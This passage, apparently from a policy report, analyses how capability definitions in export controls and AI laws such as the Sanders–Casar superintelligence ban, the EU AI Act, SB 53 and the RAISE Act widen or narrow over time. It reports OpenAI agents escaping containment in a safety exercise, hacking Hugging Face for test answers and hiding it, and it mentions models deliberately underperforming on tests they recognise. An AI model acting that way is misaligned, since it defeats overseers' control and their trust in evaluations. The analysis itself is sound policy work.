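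Most of the burden falls on exporters, who must use documents from the time to prove what a part's designers intended. Those documents may no longer exist if the part is decades old. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that this was stricter than many companies had thought the old rule was, and that the number of controlled items might rise. An exporter can ask for an insignificant part to be released from control, but the bureau says Commerce, Defense and State must all agree.

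The best figures on what followed come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Statistics of Licensing under Export Control Reform*.

| Monthly average | Before the reform | By the end of 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications to State in 15 munitions categories | 4,156 | 1,809 | −56.5% |
| Commerce approvals, all items | 1,700 | 2,465 | +45% |
| Commerce approvals, older entries only | 1,700 | 1,370 | −19% |

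Most of this reflects the simultaneous transfer of items from State's list to Commerce's, which would have moved licences under any definition. The fall in applications to State ranged from 35.7 percent for a group that included missiles and explosives to 81.3 percent for satellites, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Applications and the U.S. Exports*. The last row of the table, which covers Commerce's older entries, is more informative. If the new definition had greatly widened those entries, licences for them should have risen, other things being equal, but they fell by about a fifth. Changes in trade or new licence exceptions could also explain the fall. A direct test would be to ask ten exporters to classify the same part and compare their answers.

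Moving items to less restrictive export controls can also create risks. After oversight of most non-military firearms exports moved to the Commerce Department in 2020, the value of firearms exports rose 7 percent, from $960 million in fiscal 2017–2019 to $1.03 billion in 2021–2023. GAO attributed the rise to resellers, including those in countries it considered high-risk.

### Numbers, reviews and exemptions

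In *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*, Dave Aitel, the founder of a security company, argues for numerical limits in export controls. His example is the 2020 control on software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and other geographic images. The entry lists four technical features and no numbers. Aitel thought that three of the four were common to almost any machine-learning project, and that the same code could analyse medical scans without a licence. Whether the control applies therefore depends largely on the kind of image the software analyses. A number would have been clearer, but companies can design products to fall below a published limit, as Nvidia did with its A800 AI chip.

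Scheduled reviews can correct a number that has gone out of date, as when officials repeatedly raised the computer limits. They can also help with lists that contain no numbers. In 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public whether recently revised entries, including those for explosives and military electronics, still treated ordinary commercial items as military. The quality of a review depends on the people who respond. Officials who relied on manufacturers' forecasts, for example, raised the computer limits too far.

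Exemptions for publication and research protect a kind of activity without changing the main definition. They worked best when the activity was easy to recognise, as with the printed book in Karn's case, and worst when researchers couldn't tell whether they qualified, as with "fundamental research" in cryptography. Exemptions for published work also don't cover people who have good reason not to publish, such as a researcher privately warning a company about a flaw. The exemption the Wassenaar states later added for such warnings depends on the researcher's purpose.

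### Intent and severity

An intent requirement can distinguish between two people who hold the same chemical, as it does in the American mass-destruction offence and the chemical weapons treaty. But intent narrows a category only when prosecutors must also prove that the object was dangerous, which they didn't have to do in the FBI's fake-bomb cases. Intent is also hard to prove, because a company that sells chlorine to a front for a foreign army may know little about its customer's plans.

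A severity floor, meaning a minimum level of harm, would keep minor injuries such as a burned thumb out of a law about mass killing. American law has tried only a loose version, the undefined phrase "a significant number of people". A prosecutor could easily reach a large number by counting doses, as the fentanyl arithmetic shows. A floor based on actual deaths would be clearer but would not cover a plot that police stopped in time.

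The Missile Technology Control Regime's limit for rockets, the ability to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, offers a more practical model because an engineer can check it before anyone is hurt. Under this informal agreement among 35 governments, members apply a strong presumption of refusal to exports of missiles that reach the limit and have more freedom over less capable ones. Because the less capable missiles stay under some control, a company gains less by designing one that falls just short of the limit.

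### Reasons, appeals and expiry dates

When officials publish their reasons, other people can check them against the text of the rule. Cargill's lawyers could use the ATF's earlier letters against it, but Commerce's letter to Anthropic was private, so other developers had nothing similar to use. A right of appeal also puts pressure on officials to explain their decisions, but appeals can be slow. The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General found that officials were late in deciding which department controlled an item, and that the classification process needed to be more transparent. Agencies can also avoid a ruling by backing down, as they did in *Bernstein* and in the lawsuit over Fable.

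An expiry date makes officials decide again whether to keep a control. In 2012 the Bureau of Industry and Security created a temporary class, 0Y521, for sensitive items that no existing entry covered. A listing lasts one year. Officials can extend it for up to two more years if they have proposed a control to the relevant international regime. Any further extension requires a special determination by the under secretary. If officials do nothing, the item moves into the general class of unlisted goods, most of which need no licence.

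The image-analysis software that Aitel criticised entered this class in January 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended the control in 2021 and again in 2022, for a total of three years, according to its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). By then it was preparing to make the control permanent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Again Renews Temporary Export Control Classification on AI Software* (2022). The deadlines made officials renew the control publicly each year, but there is no sign that they came close to letting it lapse.

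An expiry clause is weak if officials can continue the same control under another power. When the statute behind Commerce's export controls expired in 2001, presidents kept the controls going for 17 years by declaring a national emergency and using a different law. Congress replaced the statute in 2018 and left out an expiry date.

### The case for deliberate breadth

People who want to evade a precise ban can read it and look for a substitute it doesn't cover, so its drafter has to foresee every substitute. The negotiators of the chemical weapons treaty wrote a broad definition for this reason, and it covered Novichok before any of the treaty's schedules listed it. The machine-gun law did not cover bump stocks because Congress was worried about rapid fire but defined machine guns by how the trigger works.

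Mistakes in the two directions can also be very unequal. Suppose a broad rule imposes a cost c on each of N harmless transactions, and lowers by p the probability of a disaster that would cost L. The rule is worth having when

p × L > N × c.

If paperwork and delay cost $5,000 for each of 10,000 harmless sales, the rule costs $50 million. It breaks even if it lowers the probability of a $50 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. These figures are illustrative, but the comparison explains why a careful official might accept many needless applications.

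A broad law also doesn't always lead to broad enforcement, as the few cases under the chemical weapons statute before *Bond* suggest. A good regulator can exempt harmless products quickly, use secret intelligence that a legislature can't debate, and respond to a weapon nobody had imagined. Narrow laws don't guarantee restraint. When officials feared Fable and had no power that clearly applied, they stretched one written for exports. If Congress had given them an explicit emergency power with its own limits, a court could have judged their actions against those limits.

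The strength of this argument depends on the regulator. N in the inequality should include the sales that companies never attempt, which licensing records don't show. Nobody can measure p with much confidence. Broad controls can also weaken the industry a government wants to keep. One stated aim of the 2013 reforms was to give foreign manufacturers less reason to design products without American parts. The regulator may lack the staff to grant exemptions promptly. According to GAO, some members of Congress have questioned whether the bureau has the resources for its growing workload. The bureau also withdrew the software letters of 2025 after a trade agreement, which makes it harder to believe that officials use broad powers only for the risks they name.

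Trusting today's officials is no reason to trust their successors, who will apply the same words. The ATF held one view of bump stocks over several administrations and abandoned it within about a year of a massacre. A legislature that wants a broad category can guard against such reversals by requiring published reasons, agreement from more than one department and an expiry date for each control. Those steps take time, however, and Commerce's emerging-technology programme produced only a few narrow controls in its first years under similar requirements.

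## Capability definitions in AI laws and proposed bans

Congress has not banned any AI capability, but two of its members have proposed a very broad ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and introduced it on 23 September. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. Its definitions still matter because Casar wants to bring back part of the bill next year, and a few words determine whether it covers a future machine or products people already use.

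### "Match" or "exceed"

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first was a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The second was a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

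The introduced bill seems narrower on the first point. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) also describes AI that "exceeds" human cognition. Neither article mentions systems that someone could easily modify.

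People in the field usually call a system that equals human reasoning "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, and keep "superintelligence" for something beyond it. A ban on systems that "match" people covers both. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. A prosecutor could have quoted Brockman's remark as evidence under the summary's wording, but it would be much weaker evidence under the bill's.

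Even "exceeds" leaves open which humans the model has to beat. Suppose a court divides cognitive work into 20 domains and finds that a model beats the average adult in 15 of them and the best specialist in 6. If "most" means more than 10, the model is a superintelligence compared with the average adult but not compared with the best specialist. Counting tasks instead of domains could also change the answer, since a model may beat people at most short written exercises and still be bad at running a business for a year. The leading models on sale in December 2026 are therefore probably banned under the summary's definition and arguably not under the bill's.

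### The precursor clause

That improvement in the main definition may not matter much, because the bill has a second, wider ban. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill's term, "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six of these and bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them.

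The first trait on the list is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, getting around restrictions to hack into computers, and modifying the system's own functions. Each of these traits can be read in at least two ways.

| Words or trait | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
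|---|---|---|
| "Automate" AI research | Runs the whole process without people | Does any part that people used to do |
| "Greatly accelerate" it | Progress becomes many times faster | Progress becomes noticeably faster |
| Help with weapons design | Gives a novice a real chance of success | Explains anything useful to a designer |
| Deceive humans | Misleads its own operators unprompted | Can write a convincing lie on request |
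| Modify its own functions | Retrains itself | Saves notes that change its later behaviour |
| "Could lead to" superintelligence | A direct step towards it | Any ability a more powerful system would need |

Every leading model falls under the wide readings, and so do some much simpler programs. Engineers have for years used software that automatically searches for good neural network settings, which automates part of AI research. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes modifies its own functions.

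Even the narrow readings would cover some of today's models. Axios reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. This looks like models deceiving their own operators, which nobody had asked them to do.

Whether current models "greatly accelerate" AI research is less clear. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Reason thinks people could debate whether a doubling is great enough, but that "automate" needs no such judgement because the sponsors said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to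 build smarter AI". That conclusion is a little hasty. A defendant could argue from the statute's wording that a system must automate "the process", not just some steps of it, and courts don't usually let a press release override a statute's text.

The bill's sponsors may want it to cover existing models, though Reason, a libertarian magazine, treats that coverage as a mistake. The sponsors described current abilities as unacceptable, and Casar told reporters only that the bill would not pause *all* AI systems. If they do want this, a prosecutor who applied the clause to a model on sale today would be enforcing it as written, and the coverage would be wide from the start rather than widened through enforcement. But the bill's label would then suggest a narrower scope than its text, as with the American mass-destruction offence, which covers pipe bombs. Voters who support a ban on superintelligence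 may not expect it to cover a program they use to write letters.

The number of traits a law requires also matters. The 1994 assault weapons ban covered a semi-automatic rifle with a detachable magazine only if it had at least two of five features, such as a folding stock or a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed features and kept selling similar rifles. Requiring only one trait out of six prevents this workaround, but the vaguest trait then determines how far the law reaches.

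These ambiguities are more serious because a person could get up to 20 years in prison and companies would face what the summary calls a "corporate death penalty." According to Reason, the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a developer whose testers had once seen a listed trait would be at greater legal risk than one whose testers hadn't looked. "Possess" could also cover a hobbyist who has downloaded a model's weights, or a safety researcher who trains a small model to lie in order to study how to detect it. A research exemption would protect the researcher but not the hobbyist.

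### Laws that impose duties instead of bans

The European Union, California and New York impose less drastic consequences for crossing a capability threshold. All three define that threshold partly by training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| Law or bill | Training compute | Main consequence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" models | More than 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | Duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine in August 2026 |
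| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Similar, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | Signed and later amended; due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Sanders–Casar pause | 10²⁵ or more | Development stops until a new department is staffed and has set rules | Introduced, not passed |

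An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best. If a company gets 40 percent of that in practice, 10,000 such chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 10,000 × 86,400) ≈ 29 days.

Reaching 10²⁶ takes ten times as many chips or ten times as long.

A model above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold is presumed to meet the Act's legal test, which is whether it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition uses the same verbs as the Sanders summary but compares a model with other models instead of with people. An older model can therefore stop meeting the test as the best models improve. The threshold stays fixed unless the European Commission amends it, which it can do without new legislation. A company whose model exceeds the threshold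 must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as covered by the same rules.

The EU AI Act's bans mostly cover uses. As adopted in 2024, Article 5 banned eight practices, including social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. A general-purpose model could do several of these things, but that alone doesn't make it illegal to sell. Focusing on uses limits the scope of the bans much better than a capability test would, but it doesn't address dangers that arise before anyone puts a model to a particular use.

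California's law sets a numerical threshold for severity, which the federal weapons laws lack. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. The "single incident" condition prevents separate deaths, such as a year of fentanyl deaths, from being counted together as one mass-casualty event. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a very capable model has fewer duties.

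In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that was closer to a ban. It would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the prohibition. The effect-based ban was therefore never enforced, so we don't know how officials would have interpreted "unreasonable".

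China's draft export list of October 2026 names 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The drafters thus addressed the question that Commerce's June order on Fable left to Anthropic's lawyers. Technology already public through open-source release or papers is exempt. The list isn't final, but according to the newsletter ChinaTalk, exporters must already register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

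### Early drift in both directions

The first clear reinterpretation of the EU Act narrowed it. Article 5's ban on inferring emotions doesn't mention biometric data, but guidelines the Commission published in February 2025 apply the ban only to inferences from such data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns. Under the guidelines, an employer may not use a webcam to judge whether a clerk is bored, but the ban doesn't cover software that reads the clerk's emails for signs of anger. The Commission had decent grounds, since the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system" refers to biometric data. The guidelines don't bind courts, so a judge could still apply the ban more broadly.

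The 10²⁵ presumption has come to cover more models, although its wording has not changed. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model widely thought to exceed the threshold. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above it.

The EU's definition of a reportable "serious incident" is less clear. The Act requires actual harm: a death or serious damage to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of a company's control.

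Nobody died in the Hugging Face attack, and stolen test answers may not amount to serious harm to property, so a company could argue on the Act's wording that it had nothing to report. A regulator could reply that the code treats such a breach as something it needs to know about, and that waiting for an injury defeats the purpose of reporting. The company probably has the better textual argument, though the regulator's is better as policy. OpenAI signed the code in 2025 and Meta declined to, so the two companies could have different reporting duties after the same accident. The reporting category has widened for companies that signed, but its limits are still open to dispute for the rest.

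On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". He told the United Nations that month that he would say "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake", Roll Call reports. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained that the order did not change the legal definition of AI, so by itself it made nothing newly legal or illegal.

The order could still cause trouble for later drafters. In the Sanders bill, "superintelligence" means a kind of machine the bill would ban, while in an agency memo the word now also covers mail-sorting software. A statute with its own definition avoids this confusion, but it could affect a contract, grant condition or international communiqué that uses the word without defining it. American military-assistance law already uses the term "weapon of mass destruction" without defining it, and the fentanyl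 order showed how much discretion that leaves to officials.

### A product whose abilities change after sale

Earlier technology laws mostly dealt with things whose capabilities were fixed when they were made. Engineers could work out a rocket's range from its design, and an encryption program did the same thing on every computer. An AI model's developer chooses the training data and the amount of compute, but has to test the model to find out what it can do, and users keep discovering more capabilities after release.

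Those abilities also depend on what surrounds the model. The same model may fail at a task when it must answer immediately and succeed when it can search the web, run code and try again. Somebody could therefore push a model into a banned category by writing better instructions for it, without the developer doing anything. The closest precedent in the older laws is the bump stock, although that is a physical accessory and an addition to an AI model can be just text.

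Safeguards also complicate the question of which systems a ban covers. Fable and Mythos ran on the same underlying model, but only Mythos would readily help with hacking. A ban on systems that "exhibit" a dangerous ability might therefore cover only Mythos, while a ban on systems with the "capacity" for it would cover both. The summary's phrase "can easily be modified" falls between the two, because coverage would depend on how hard the safeguards are to bypass. "Easily" could mean an afternoon's work by an amateur or a month's work by an expert team.

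Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose AI model takes on the duties of a developer if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This threshold is easy to check, but it was designed to assign duties and would be a poor test of danger, because removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

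### Four ways to write a ban

Supporters of a ban disagree about what it should name, and the Sanders bill combines most of the options.

A drafter can define a banned capability by its outcome, as the bill does when it bans systems able to destroy or disempower humanity. This definition states the feared harm exactly, can't be outdated by new engineering methods, and gives small companies with harmless products nothing to worry about. But nobody can safely test whether a system meets it. A chemist can show that a gram of nerve agent is lethal without attacking a city, whereas there is no agreed small-scale test for the ability to disempower humanity. A court would have to choose between expert predictions, and the law would cover either almost no systems or any system that a persuasive expert considered dangerous.

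A ban that names precursor capabilities lets officials act earlier and gives them something to observe. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would ban superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Supporters of precursor bans can point to nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors measure plutonium rather than guess a government's plans. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

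A kilogram weighs the same whoever measures it, though, while the result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that testers see at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, testers who try 10 times have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success, and testers who try the same model 500 times have about a 99 percent chance. Skilled prompting or better tools can also raise the chance of success on each attempt, and a model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly.

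Under a criminal ban, this gives developers a reason to test less thoroughly, because the most conscientious developer is the most likely to find evidence against itself. A workable law would have to specify the test conditions, much as a limit on a gun's rate of fire would have to specify the shooter. For instance, it might say that a model has the capability if an independent team with a month of access and a set budget succeeds in one run out of twenty. Developers would then aim to pass that test, but everyone would know what the law forbade.

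Compute limits avoid the testing problem. Officials can apply them before a model exists, two people calculating the compute should get roughly the same answer, and large data centres are hard to hide. The Sanders–Casar pause uses this method. Sanders's March bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), targets an earlier step in the supply chain and would halt new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards.

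The objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a proxy for capability and can become a poor one. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier AI safety bill in 2024 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10²⁶ figure, presumably because nobody had offered a better first filter. Thresholds based on training compute also leave out the compute a model uses while answering questions, which can make it considerably more capable. Such thresholds suit laws that require reports and tests better than laws that impose prison sentences, because a wrong classification under a reporting law leads only to paperwork.

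The remaining option is broad wording with a strong regulator. The best argument for it is that if people don't yet know which ability is dangerous, a broad ban that officials later narrow is safer than a precise ban on the wrong ability, and waiting for a perfect definition could take longer than building the dangerous system. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, but opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. Senator Josh Hawley's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would start more modestly, with an Energy Department programme to evaluate advanced systems.

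The result depends on how the regulator is allowed to act. Commerce's private letters on chips and models are the strongest reason for doubt, because a vague standard and a quick procedure let a few officials change what the category covers. The pause in the Sanders bill has a related weakness. Stan says it would end once the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who liked AI could hasten its end by declaring a minimal staff complete.

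Casar now prefers a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He told a podcast in November that it should be a priority and might attract Republicans. Reason notes that the existing bill uses the term once and never defines it. Drafters would have to decide whether the ban covers a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people choose the experiments. If the offence is improvement "without human control", companies will have a person approve each step, and drafters will need to specify how much that person must understand.

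### What the record predicts

The earlier cases support some expectations about these clauses if legislators enact or keep the wording described here. Outsiders would be able to tell if any of these expectations turned out to be wrong.

| Clause | Expected change | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar list of precursor traits, if enacted as introduced | Covers leading models at once, then narrows through guidance, exemptions or non-enforcement | Officials keep all models with a listed trait off the market for two years |
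| "Could lead to" superintelligence, if officials can apply it by private order | Widens to traits that aren't on the list | Three years of orders that rely only on the listed traits |
| The same words, if each new trait needs a published technical rule | Barely changes | Officials add several traits within three years |
| EU presumption at 10²⁵ operations | Covers more models each year until the Commission raises it | The number of notified models stays flat through 2028 with no amendment |
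| California's and New York's limit of 10²⁶ | Misses some models as capable as those it covered in 2026 | No model trained below the limit matches them on dangerous-capability tests by the end of 2029 |
| EU "serious incident" | Widens in practice to breaches that hurt nobody | The Commission or a court says companies needn't report them |
| A "skinny" ban on self-improvement without human control | Narrows as companies add nominal approvals | Regulators successfully punish a company whose staff approved every step |
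| China's exclusion of remote access, if it survives in the final list | Narrows the control as companies offer restricted models as online services | Officials start treating such services as exports |

The two predictions about "could lead to" are the most useful pair because the wording is the same in both and only the procedure differs. They are based on the contrast between Commerce's letters, which spread from weapons programmes to commercial chips, and its emerging-technology mandate, which produced few rules. This evidence comes from one agency in one country, so a single well-documented exception should count heavily against the predictions.

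More cases support the forecast that officials would narrow the Sanders bill's scope early on. In the encryption and intrusion software cases, for example, officials retreated under pressure from companies and researchers who stood to lose. The forecast could still fail because some people fear that AI could kill everyone, which nobody feared from exported encryption. If an AI system did something terrible in the law's first year, the public might insist that officials enforce the law in full. The Las Vegas shooting had a similar effect on the firearms agency.

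The compute predictions are easier to check than the others, but checking them would reveal little about how officials behave, because a rising count of models above 10²⁵ FLOP would mostly reflect cheaper chips and larger budgets. The Commission's response when companies claim the exception for models that are above the threshold but no longer among the most advanced will be better evidence. Routine approval would mean that the Act's relative definition controls the category, while refusal would mean that the fixed number does.
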